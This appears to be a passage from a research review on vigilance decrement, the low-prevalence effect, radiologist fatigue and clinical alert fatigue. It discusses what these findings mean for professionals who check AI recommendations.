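| What a break must provide | Rest from self-control | Rest from self-control | A change in what else seems worthwhile | Time for the substance to clear |

The saved-resource theory, which is about something running out, and the build-up theory, which is about something accumulating, make the same predictions about bonuses. The difference between them may therefore matter little to an employer. Both predict that a bonus in the last hour of a shift improves work in that hour but worsens later work, so it would suit an occasional emergency better than a daily routine.

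Studying breaks could in principle distinguish the theories. If fatigue is an opportunity cost, switching to a more interesting task should help about as much as resting, and a short break with nothing pleasant to do may not help at all. If fatigue depends on a substance in the brain, only time should help, and a demanding new task could make the fatigue worse. Recovery might be slow, since people in an experiment described in *Effort-based decision-making and cognitive fatigue* still showed signs of mental fatigue 20 minutes after a 32-minute memory task. Wiehler and colleagues say researchers still need to study how glutamate levels recover during rest and sleep, so their theory does not yet predict how long a reviewer's break should be.

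An effort-cost account could explain why attention lapsed among the navy sonar operators who inspired Baumeister, even though few incentives are stronger than staying alive. The checking rule multiplies the loss by the probability of an error, and a submarine is very unlikely to appear in any given minute, so another minute of watching may have seemed worth very little. Ego depletion could also explain the lapses, if the operators could no longer sustain their attention.

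## The decline of vigilance in monitoring and search tasks

Research on vigilance, including the work on sonar operators that gave Baumeister his idea, began fifty years before research on ego depletion. In the 1940s, psychologists found that people who watch for rare signals notice fewer of them as the watch goes on, a pattern they call the vigilance decrement.

The vigilance decrement differs from decision fatigue in what goes wrong and how soon. Decision fatigue is supposed to build up over many choices and change which option a person picks. The vigilance decrement is a failure to notice something, and it can affect a person who has hardly had to respond. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task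 in which people watch a stream of images and respond only to those that stay on the screen slightly longer than the rest. In this task, the decline appears after about three minutes.

A vigilance decrement or decision fatigue could each cause a pharmacist who checks an AI's predictions to miss more errors. The vigilance decrement should appear in the first half hour and then level off, while decision fatigue should keep growing as the pharmacist makes more decisions.

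### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his results in 1948.

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a pointer that moved around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second. Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the pointer occasionally skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, so 1% of the movements were signals.

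Detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. People who took a 30-minute break after the first half hour recovered completely.

In another version, participants also had to listen for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their performance then rose sharply. Warning people in advance about a "danger zone", in which they should expect more signals, had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, conclude from Mackworth's work that interruptions and feedback help, while urging people to pay attention does not. But the telephone message both interrupted participants and urged them to try harder, so that condition alone can't show which mattered.

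### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses of attention

People may miss more signals because they have become worse at telling signals from background events (lower sensitivity) or because they want more evidence before they respond (a higher criterion). They may also miss signals during lapses, when they are not attending to the task at all.

Lapses are easy to mistake for a mixture of the other two. The fresh reviewer in the earlier example rejected 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If that reviewer now accepts one recommendation in five without looking, the rates drop to 56% and 8%. The standard formulas then give a d′ of 1.56, down from 1.81, and a c of 0.63, up from 0.38, although the reviewer judges the rest of the recommendations exactly as before.

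Researchers began to disagree in 1963 about what changes when vigilance declines. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people needed stronger evidence before reporting a signal (a higher criterion) but were no worse at telling signals from non-signals (sensitivity). Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile such results. In his review and experiments, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

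A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues then suggested that the loss was much more widespread. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them. The average effect size was 0.71, but the team calculated it differently from an ordinary Cohen's d, so it isn't comparable with the figures for ego depletion.

In 2016, Thomson and colleagues argued that many of the reported losses in sensitivity were not real. People in vigilance experiments make so few false alarms that a stricter criterion for reporting a signal can look like lower sensitivity.

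Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 3.5, but the criterion rises, so that the hit rate falls from 70% to 50% and the false-alarm rate falls from about 0.15% to 0.02%. With 200 non-signals in each period, the observer will usually make no false alarms in either. Because d′ can't be calculated from a rate of zero, researchers often substitute half a false alarm, which here gives a rate of 0.25%. The measured d′ then falls from 3.33 to 2.81, even though sensitivity has not changed.

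Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. One group also saw words for other creatures, which drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these similar words, only the criterion changed over time. When they pooled the similar words with the easy non-targets, sensitivity also seemed to fall.

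Support for this finding is mixed. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) reports replicating the result with corrected measures of signal detection but not with traditional ones. Klein and Feltmate also object that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older literature. In one experiment, for example, Parasuraman had asked people to rate their confidence after every event, which gives a measure of sensitivity that depends less on rare false alarms. He still found a loss of sensitivity in the fast memory task.

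A newer method can separate all three explanations. Researchers vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people respond at each strength. A higher criterion shifts this curve towards stronger signals, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because someone who isn't paying attention misses even obvious signals.

McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found all three changes. Later work has mostly confirmed the higher criterion and the lapses, but not the loss of sensitivity. In *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021) compared the first and last four minutes of an online task and found decisive evidence for more lapses, strong evidence for a higher criterion and only very weak evidence for lower sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) reached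 a similar conclusion in a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* also reached a similar conclusion, and found a change in how often people guessed.

These studies used similar tasks, and several shared researchers. However, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance* applied the method to existing data from 553 people who had done a different task. The results also suggested that changes in the response criterion and lapse rate contribute to the decline in vigilance.

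The distinction affects which errors a reviewer misses. A reviewer with a higher criterion still looks at each recommendation and should catch the blatant errors, whereas one who has a lapse can miss any error, however obvious.

### Too much work or too little?

According to overload theories, vigilance declines because watching for a faint signal is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. In support, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which more demanding tasks produced a steeper decline, and evidence that lack of sleep makes it worse.

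According to underload theories, vigilance declines because monotonous tasks bore people and their minds wander. Experiments also support these theories. People report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and some do better when researchers make the task more varied or engaging.

Both could be right if performance is best at a moderate level of demand. In one experiment, performance declined when mental load was low or high but not when it was intermediate, although Hemmerich and colleagues note that this result does not always replicate. Older experiments are also hard to reconcile. Jerison found that when people monitored three displays at once, the decrement appeared from the first signal. Adams and colleagues found little or no decrement when people watched between 6 and 36 signal sources for several hours. Their participants missed many signals throughout, though, so the absence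 of a decrement does not always indicate good performance.

Practice may help explain some of the differences. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could do a detection task almost automatically. Performance on that task then stayed stable, and declined only on tasks that still needed deliberate effort. This would favour experienced professionals, as long as their work is regular enough to become automatic.

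According to Klein and Feltmate, an analysis of 30 published studies suggested that people start a watch expecting too many signals. As they learn how rare signals are, they respond less often, so they make fewer hits and fewer false alarms. This is a sensible adjustment to the evidence. It would explain the decline without overload or boredom, and it fits the finding that the criterion rises.

But learning can't be the whole explanation. Mackworth's participants recovered completely after half an hour's rest, even though they presumably had not forgotten how rare the skips were. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people trained with frequent signals continue to detect more of them in a later test, so expectations carry over between sessions.

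### Rare targets are easier to miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that making targets rare causes people to miss a larger share of them, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage-screening task, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect depends on how often targets appear, not on how long someone has been searching, so it can affect people who are not tired.

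Training doesn't prevent the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the prevalence of targets well below 1% in cancer screening and baggage checks.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. Searchers may require stronger evidence before reporting a target because they expect to find nothing, they may get so used to answering "no" that they respond too soon, or their minds may wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) supports the last explanation. The study compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials among 60 people.

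When a professional reviews automated advice, the rare target is a wrong recommendation. The pill-checking model's normal error rate, about 1.5%, is close to the 1% condition in Wolfe's experiment. As software improves and its errors become rarer, reviewers may become more likely to miss each remaining error.

Better software can still be safer overall. The table applies Wolfe's miss rates to 1,000 recommendations, assuming reviewers behave like the people in that experiment.

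| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong recommendations | Miss rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The number of missed errors falls from 35 to 3. Someone who measured a 50% miss rate and assumed it would stay the same would predict only 0.7 missed errors, less than a quarter of the real figure. Tests that contain many errors, such as the experiment by Lester and colleagues, can therefore make human review look much more reliable than it will be at work.

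The low-prevalence effect can also look like fatigue. If a reviewer becomes less suspicious during a shift because errors turn out to be rare, the catch rate will fall, but rest will not necessarily restore it.

Remedies have mostly been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer worked, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested catch trials, which are known targets inserted among the ordinary images, and found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. An employer who plants known errors among an AI's recommendations may therefore gain less than expected.

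### The mammography trial

Breast screening has most of the features that should produce a vigilance decrement. In England, two specialists, usually radiologists or specially trained radiographers, examine each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. They usually read 30 to 50 women's images in a batch without a break, at about two women a minute, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the published plan for a large trial. Fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer that screening finds.

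Both readers normally go through the batch in the same order. If their vigilance declines along the way, both will be least vigilant for the same women. Reversing the order for one reader should help, because every woman near the end of one reader's batch would be near the start of the other's.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this idea at 46 screening centres with 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Each time a reader opened a new batch, software randomly assigned the two readers to view it in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers knew their own reading direction but not whether their colleague's was the same.

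| | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The team designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, and the confidence interval excludes a difference of that size.

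This comparison is weaker evidence about individual readers than the size of the trial suggests, because the second reader already catches many of the first reader's mistakes. Suppose each reader independently misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 30% in the second half. If they read in the same order, together they miss 1% of cancers in the first half and 9% in the second, an average of 5%. If they read in opposite orders, together they miss 3% throughout. Reversing the order would therefore catch only another 2% of cancers, or about 0.02% of all women screened. That difference is well within the confidence interval, so even a steep decline in individual readers' performance could have gone unnoticed.

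The better evidence comes from another analysis, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues added after the trial to test whether the first reader found fewer cancers later in the batch. The odds of detecting a cancer in the 40th case were 0.987 times the odds in the first (95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). At the lower limit, a reader would find about 7% fewer cancers by the end of the batch. This result rules out the 22% drop in the example above, where the reader's catch rate falls from 90% to 70%.

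Nobody knows how many cancers both readers missed, but this matters less here than in most field studies. The software reversed the first reader's order for about half of the batches, so a case near the start of a batch was about as likely to be read late as early. Early and late positions should therefore have contained similar numbers of cancers, and finding equal numbers in both means the readers caught equal shares. The balance is imperfect because only long batches have a 40th case, but adjusting for the woman's age and previous screening barely changed the result.

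Individual readers did recall fewer women later in the sequence, from 6.4% in the first position to 4.6% in the 40th. Differences between the women explain part of this fall, since adjusting for them reduced the fall in the odds of recall from 17% to 11%. Readers still found as many cancers while ordering fewer unnecessary recalls, so their accuracy improved slightly. A researcher looking only at recalls might have mistaken this change for carelessness caused by fatigue.

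The batches were long enough for a decrement to appear, since forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes and most of the decline in laboratory tasks happens within that time. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that experience may protect the readers, or that people have stronger incentives in a clinic than in a laboratory. They also suggest that readers start with such a low threshold for recall that raising it slightly would lead them to miss few additional cancers. This would not protect a reviewer who rarely questions an AI's advice, because that reviewer's threshold is already high.

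The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the experiments largely cause the decline in vigilance by forcing people to watch something that doesn't interest them. The trial fits this argument, but Hemmerich and colleagues reply that studies of driving, surveillance and military monitoring have found similar declines outside the laboratory. A more cautious conclusion is that skilled people doing important work at their own pace can work for half an hour without a large decline.

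The trial provides less evidence about changes over a whole day. With the trial's two groups combined, the cancer detection rate was 0.85% both for batches that were each reader's first of the day and for batches that both readers read later. But readers examined a median of only two batches a day, and the researchers did not record what else the readers did, how long they worked or when they took breaks.

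### Radiologists at the end of a day or night

Experiments that test radiologists before and after work suggest that a long day lowers accuracy a little and a night shift lowers it more. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews the main ones. Elizabeth Krupinski led the first three in the table, and Tarek Hanna led the fourth. All used fixed sets of images, so differences between patients can't easily explain the results.

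| Task | Comparison | Accuracy when rested | Accuracy when tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bone fractures | 40 readers before and after a day's work | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| Finding lung nodules on CT scans | 22 trainees before and after a day's work | 79% | 75% |
| Finding major fractures on CT scans | 20 rested radiologists and 20 others after eight hours' work | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| Reading bone X-rays | 12 radiologists by day and after a night shift | 0.926 | 0.806 |

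The lung nodule study also included 22 fully qualified radiologists, whose accuracy did not differ significantly between the start and end of the day.

Each score for bone fractures is an area under the curve, which is the probability that a reader will rate a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. This measure does not depend on the reader's criterion, so the fall from 0.885 to 0.852 is a loss of sensitivity, equivalent to d′ dropping from about 1.70 to 1.48.

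Eye strain may be part of the cause. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that the same readers found it harder to focus at the end of the day and reported more eye strain. It also lists decision fatigue as a source of radiologists' errors, but these experiments can't confirm that. None of them directly tested whether the readers who felt most tired, or had the most eye strain, made the most mistakes.

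The night-shift result is the largest, but it comes from only 12 people. It also combines the effects of long hours, lost sleep, and working during normal sleeping hours. It is therefore poor evidence about the eighth hour of an ordinary day shift.

Test images also contain far more abnormalities than most radiologists normally see, and a mistake on them harms nobody. Studies of real reports avoid these problems, but researchers lose control over which patients are compared. Most of these studies count major discrepancies, cases where a later reading differs from the first in a way that could affect the patient.

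Ruutiainen and colleagues examined 8,062 images read by ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours. The rate of major discrepancies was 2% in the last two hours and 1% earlier. Hanna and colleagues studied 2.9 million examinations and also found that major discrepancies were more common later in shifts, as well as on longer and busier shifts.

*Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a 2025 review, reports that radiologists' errors occurred on average 8.97 hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. The average is hard to interpret without knowing when the same radiologists made their correct readings, because if they did most of their work late in the shift, most of their errors would occur then too.

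In the same review, the rate of major discrepancies for X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT scans was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15% to 0.23%. Patients scanned at night are more likely to be emergencies, so even these small differences may not come from tiredness.

Smaller studies have found no clear difference in errors between day and night. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* compared errors on 1,006 X-rays and found no significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts. A published *Correction* reports that trainees made more errors at night, but that the increase was not statistically significant. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, a 2025 study of emergency reports, senior staff corrected slightly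 fewer of the reports written at night than of those written by day. The junior radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night, compared with 26 by day, so a lighter workload may have offset any tiredness.

Stinton and colleagues analysed part of the data from the mammography trial by time of day. Readers were about 7% more likely to recall a woman in the evening than at other times, but the cancer detection rate did not differ significantly. Recalls fell within batches, so it would be hard to attribute both changes to the same kind of fatigue.

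Together, the field studies make it plausible that errors rise after about ten hours, especially among trainees. They provide much weaker evidence that performance declines within a normal eight-hour day.

### Breaks and changes of task

In the laboratory, even short interruptions help people stay vigilant. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched a display like Mackworth's clock while also responding to flashes of light. People who were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes showed a much smaller decline in detecting signals, and their reactions to the flashes slowed much less, than people who worked without interruption. Another early study found that a longer interruption after 40 minutes improved reaction times more than a shorter one.

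Other changes to the work have had mixed results. Hemmerich and colleagues report that people do better when they control the pace of the task, as most professionals who review recommendations can. Rewards also improve performance, but only briefly.

None of this establishes how often a radiologist or pharmacist should rest. In 2019, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton wrote that nobody had yet robustly tested break schedules or interruptions in real radiology work. The hospital in the 2025 study of emergency reports limits shifts to 12 hours and requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours afterwards. Its correction rate stayed stable late in the night. The researchers attribute this to these rules, but they had no comparison group working without them.

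Evidence on rotating people between tasks is weaker still. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest moving the most safety-critical work to the start of a shift, but only as an idea for future research. The theories also predict different results from rotation. Even a demanding new task should help if monotony causes the decline, but not if overload does.

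## Alert fatigue in clinical decision support

People who watch for rare signals miss some of them, so hospitals use software to do part of the watching. Clinical decision support software compares a doctor's orders and a patient's record with a set of rules, and shows an alert when something seems wrong. The doctor then only has to decide whether the alert is right, rather than find the problem.

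Doctors in many hospitals override most clinical decision support alerts, and researchers often blame alert fatigue. According to *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, the idea comes from alarm fatigue in aviation and nuclear power, where many alarms were false. Even well-rested doctors can have alert fatigue.

### How prescribing software produces alerts

*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the software at a large hospital in Seoul. As a doctor enters the drug, dose and route, the software checks each against a commercial drug database for wrong doses, duplicate drugs, drug interactions, and conflicts with the patient's age, sex, allergies, diseases or pregnancy. Any alert appears as a line of text in the order form, so the doctor can carry on without responding. Doctors in the emergency department received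 about 14 alerts for every 100 medication orders.

Other hospitals use pop-ups that block the screen. *The Effects of Medication Alerts on Prescriber Response in a Pediatric Hospital* (Dexheimer, Kirkendall and colleagues, 2017) is a study of a children's hospital in Cincinnati where a pop-up appears after the prescriber enters an order but before they sign it. The prescriber can give a reason for overriding each warning, override them all with one button, or cancel and return to the order.

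General rules produce false alarms because they leave out much of what the doctor knows. The Cincinnati hospital applied the same dose limits throughout, so cancer specialists often received overdose warnings for doses they intended. Software may also repeat an interaction warning each time a doctor renews a prescription, even if the patient has taken both drugs for years.

Hospitals also use alerts to remind doctors about recommended care, such as a flu vaccine or cancer screening. These reminders often appear when a doctor opens a patient's record, which may be long before the doctor is ready to consider them.

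### Why most alerts can be false alarms

Even fairly accurate software produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose 1% of orders have a problem, and the software flags 90% of those orders and leaves 90% of the harmless ones alone (a sensitivity and specificity of 90%). About 92% of its alerts will then be false alarms.

| | Orders | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a problem | 100 | 90 |
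| Harmless orders | 9,900 | 990 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,080 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are real, so their positive predictive value is about 8%. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

Here p is the share of orders with a problem, H is the share of problem orders that the software flags, and F is the share of harmless orders that it flags.

Suppose a system issues 1,080 alerts, of which 990 are false. A doctor who judges every alert perfectly will override those 990, an override rate of 92%. A doctor who overrides 990 alerts at random, without reading any, has the same override rate but will dismiss about 82 of the 90 real alerts.

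Catching more problem orders barely improves the predictive value, which would rise only to about 9% if the software flagged 99% of them. Leaving 99% of the harmless orders unflagged instead would raise it to about 48%, because there are 99 times as many harmless orders as problem ones.

### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

Researchers have to review individual cases to find out whether overrides are justified, and the two sets of results below come from such reviews. The first covers about two million outpatient medication orders, which produced 157,483 alerts. The second covers three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, and its overall override rate is for alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs.

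| | Outpatients | Hospital inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that clinicians overrode | 52.6% | 73.3% |
| Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate | 53% | About 60% |
| Appropriate overrides of allergy alerts | 92% | 96.5% |
| Appropriate overrides of kidney-related alerts | 12% | 2.2% |

The override rate is a poor guide to which alerts clinicians should have followed. Outpatient clinicians overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of kidney-related alerts, but most of the allergy overrides were appropriate and most of the kidney overrides were not. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) also found that clinicians overrode about 80% of more than 150,000 allergy warnings, and independent reviewers judged over 96% of the overrides appropriate.

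The results also show a safety problem. If the reviewed overrides were typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 25% of all alerts in the outpatient study and 29% in the hospital study. Even if every alert they accepted was warranted, outpatient clinicians heeded at most two thirds of warranted alerts, and hospital clinicians at most about half.

But a doctor may wrongly override an alert for reasons other than fatigue, such as not knowing how poor kidney function affects a drug or finding the alert unclear. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), suggest that fatigue is more likely if clinicians override every type of alert at a similar rate, since that would mean they no longer distinguish between them. The outpatient results are mixed, with similar override rates for kidney and allergy alerts but widely varying rates for other types.

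Doctors in the Seoul emergency department overrode a smaller share of alerts for the most severely ill patients (57%) than for the least ill (69%). Trainees overrode 64% of alerts and senior doctors 56%, though one might expect the reverse if experienced doctors had grown tired of alerts.

### Three explanations that do not require tiredness

Researchers have proposed three main mechanisms for alert fatigue.

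Overload happens when too many alerts arrive together, or when a doctor has too much else to think about. The doctor then lacks the time or attention to separate useful alerts from useless ones.

Habituation, or desensitisation, means responding less to an alert after seeing it many times. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Australian junior doctors, one of whom said that changing an alert's colour would not help for long because people stop noticing any alert after it appears 20 times in a day. Permission prompts from AI agents can repeat in the same way, although the quickest response to them is usually to approve.

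Clinicians learn to distrust alerts when they find that few are useful. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one clinician could not remember ever catching a new case of sepsis because of the hospital's sepsis alert. Distrust can be reasonable, since an alert that is nearly always wrong deserves less attention. Doctors can also learn this distrust from each other. Some junior doctors in Newton and colleagues' study had watched coworkers complain about alerts and click through them, so a new doctor could start ignoring alerts on the first day.

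The three mechanisms predict different changes over time.

| | When the response should fall | When it should recover |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Within minutes, as alerts or other work pile up | As soon as there is less to do |
| Habituation | Gradually, as the same alert keeps appearing | After a long gap, or when the alert looks different |
| Learned distrust | While the doctor learns how useful the alerts are, after which it levels off | When the alerts improve and the doctor notices |
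| Tiredness | As hours of work or lost sleep add up | After rest |

Overload could make doctors ignore more alerts at the end of a shift if they are busiest then, but a busy first hour would have the same effect. Habituation and distrust should persist even after a good night's sleep.

### Testing overload against habituation

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested the first two mechanisms with records from a network of community clinics in and around New York. From January 2010 to June 2013, the 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners in the study received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

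If overload lowers acceptance, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more patients, more complex patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts. The results for reminders supported some of these predictions:

- For each additional reminder per visit, acceptance was 30% lower.
- For each increase of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats, acceptance was 10% lower. A repeat was a reminder that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year.
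- Clinicians with more complex patients accepted fewer reminders, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for other factors.
- The number of patients or visits per year made no detectable difference.

Repeats were common. They made up 26% of the median clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts. (The paper's abstract has these two figures the wrong way round.)

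The 30% figure could reflect overload from limited visit time rather than reduced attention. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians have time to act on only a fixed number per visit, an increase from 3.2 to 4.2 reminders would lower the acceptance rate by 24% (3.2 ÷ 4.2 = 0.76), even if they read every reminder.

The result for repeats also has more than one explanation. Ancker and colleagues could not check whether each of more than a million alerts was useful, so they used repeats as a rough measure of useless ones. The finding therefore fits learned distrust at least as well as overload. Some clinicians may also have been standing by an earlier decision. They overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

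Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which does not fit a simple overload account. Ancker and colleagues suspect that something they did not measure, such as patients taking many drugs, explains this.

The null result for workload is weak evidence about busy periods, because the study counted patients and visits over a whole year. A part-time doctor may see few patients in a year and still have a busy afternoon. The study also compared clinicians with each other and did not examine whether the same clinician accepted fewer reminders at busier times.

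To test habituation, Ancker and colleagues looked at six new reminders that had run for at least six months. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, many of whom had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. The researchers conclude that the evidence does not support desensitisation, but six reminders are too few to rule it out. The drug alerts could not have added much evidence, because their response rate was almost zero and had little room to fall.

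Other evidence on overload is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which experts judged whether doctors should have overridden drug interaction warnings. Only the number of less important alerts appearing at the same time predicted inappropriate overrides. But a large review had found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. Overload may depend more on how many alerts arrive together than on how many a doctor sees in all.

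### Changes over weeks and months

The best evidence for habituation comes from a study of alerts that invited doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) spent 36 weeks following 178 doctors who had been randomly assigned to receive the alerts. The response rate fell by 2.7% in each successive period but was still between 30% and 40% at the end.

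Health Data Management reports that each period lasted two weeks, whereas Ancker and colleagues describe the fall as weekly. Two weeks fits the results better. The response rate began at about 50% and would end at about 31% if it fell by 2.7% every two weeks, or about 19% if it fell by that much every week.

Doctors' referral rates fell much further, from about 33% to 9%, according to Health Data Management. Habituation could explain part of this, but doctors may also have referred the most suitable patients first and may have learned that the remaining alerts were rarely worth acting on.

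The response rate fell by about 15 percentage points over 36 weeks, or roughly 180 working days. Whatever caused this drop, less than a tenth of a percentage point per day is far too slow to explain a decline during a shift.

Seeing many other alerts may contribute more to alert fatigue than seeing the same alert repeatedly. Murad, Tsugawa and Elashoff (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, studied doctors' responses to a depression alert that did not interrupt their work. Doctors who had seen the most alerts of all kinds in the previous 90 days used it 19.8% of the time, compared with 39.3% for those who had seen the fewest. Competing alerts in the same visit reduced its use only among doctors with a moderate number of recent alerts.

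This looks more like a general loss of interest in alerts than habituation to a particular one. It also lasted too long to be overload during a single visit. But nobody assigned the number of alerts at random, so doctors who received many may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients.

Doctors do not always respond less to alerts as they gain experience. In Cincinnati, trainee doctors' response to medication alerts stayed fairly constant after they began their training. By then they may already have learned to ignore most alerts, or the alerts may have remained about as useful as before.

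### Alerts that close within three seconds

Quick dismissal is another possible sign of alert fatigue. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1,226,644 pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of hospital alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. The study excluded drug interaction alerts, which the researchers could not time accurately.

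A fast response may mean that nobody read the alert, but three seconds can be enough to read a short or familiar message. *Workload and workflow implications*, a review of software for general practice, describes a study that assumed every reminder open for less than three seconds was ignored. But one of the junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed paid most attention to alerts of about ten words, because the brain can process them in that time.

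A new alert at Duke appeared when a patient had uncontrolled blood pressure and required the doctor to choose or type a planned response. Doctors spent a median of 10 seconds on it during the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month onwards. They may have started paying less attention, but they may also have learned where to click. Because the time stopped falling after three months, practice is at least as plausible an explanation as a continuing loss of attention.

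The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them in total, so the time itself is unlikely to wear people out. Elias and colleagues suggest that the interruptions do more harm, since an alert can distract a doctor from another task. The 5% of clinicians with the most alerts saw an average of 169 a month and spent about 13 minutes on them.

Clinicians spent longer on alerts about patient safety, a median of 5.2 seconds compared with 2.6 for other types. They may have recognised important alerts and read them more carefully. But safety alerts were also rarer and more often required a typed answer or a change to an order, which takes time even if the clinician has not read the alert.

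### Time of day and hours worked

No study seems to have measured how override rates change with the hours a clinician has worked. The closest evidence concerns the time of day and does not show a steady decline.

In Cincinnati, Dexheimer and colleagues studied 562,799 medication alerts over two years and measured how often prescribers cancelled or changed an order after an alert. Prescribers did so most often around midnight or 2am and least often at 7am. If sleepiness were the main influence, the rate should have been among the lowest in the middle of the night.

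The low point at 7am could still reflect fatigue among doctors at the end of a night shift, but other doctors had just arrived, and the study did not record how long each prescriber had worked. Orders also differ by hour, and doctors write many of them during morning rounds, often in batches and under time pressure.

Prescribers who saw about 49 alerts in a day had the highest response rate, 38%, although Dexheimer and colleagues had predicted that prescribers would respond less as they received more alerts. This does not mean that 49 is an ideal number, because specialists who receive many alerts may order different drugs from those who receive few. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each alert tires the prescriber a little.

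The flu vaccination prompt that Hsiang and colleagues mention gives some indirect evidence on whether staff respond less to prompts as they tire. According to *Penn Medicine's Active Choice to Increase Flu Vaccination Throughout the Day*, three clinics used it to have medical assistants ask patients about the vaccine and prepare an order for the doctor to review. The prompt raised vaccination by about 9 percentage points, and HealthDay reports that the increase was similar throughout the day. If fatigue had made staff less responsive, the benefit should have shrunk in the afternoon. The prompt may have avoided this problem by giving the first step to someone other than the doctor.

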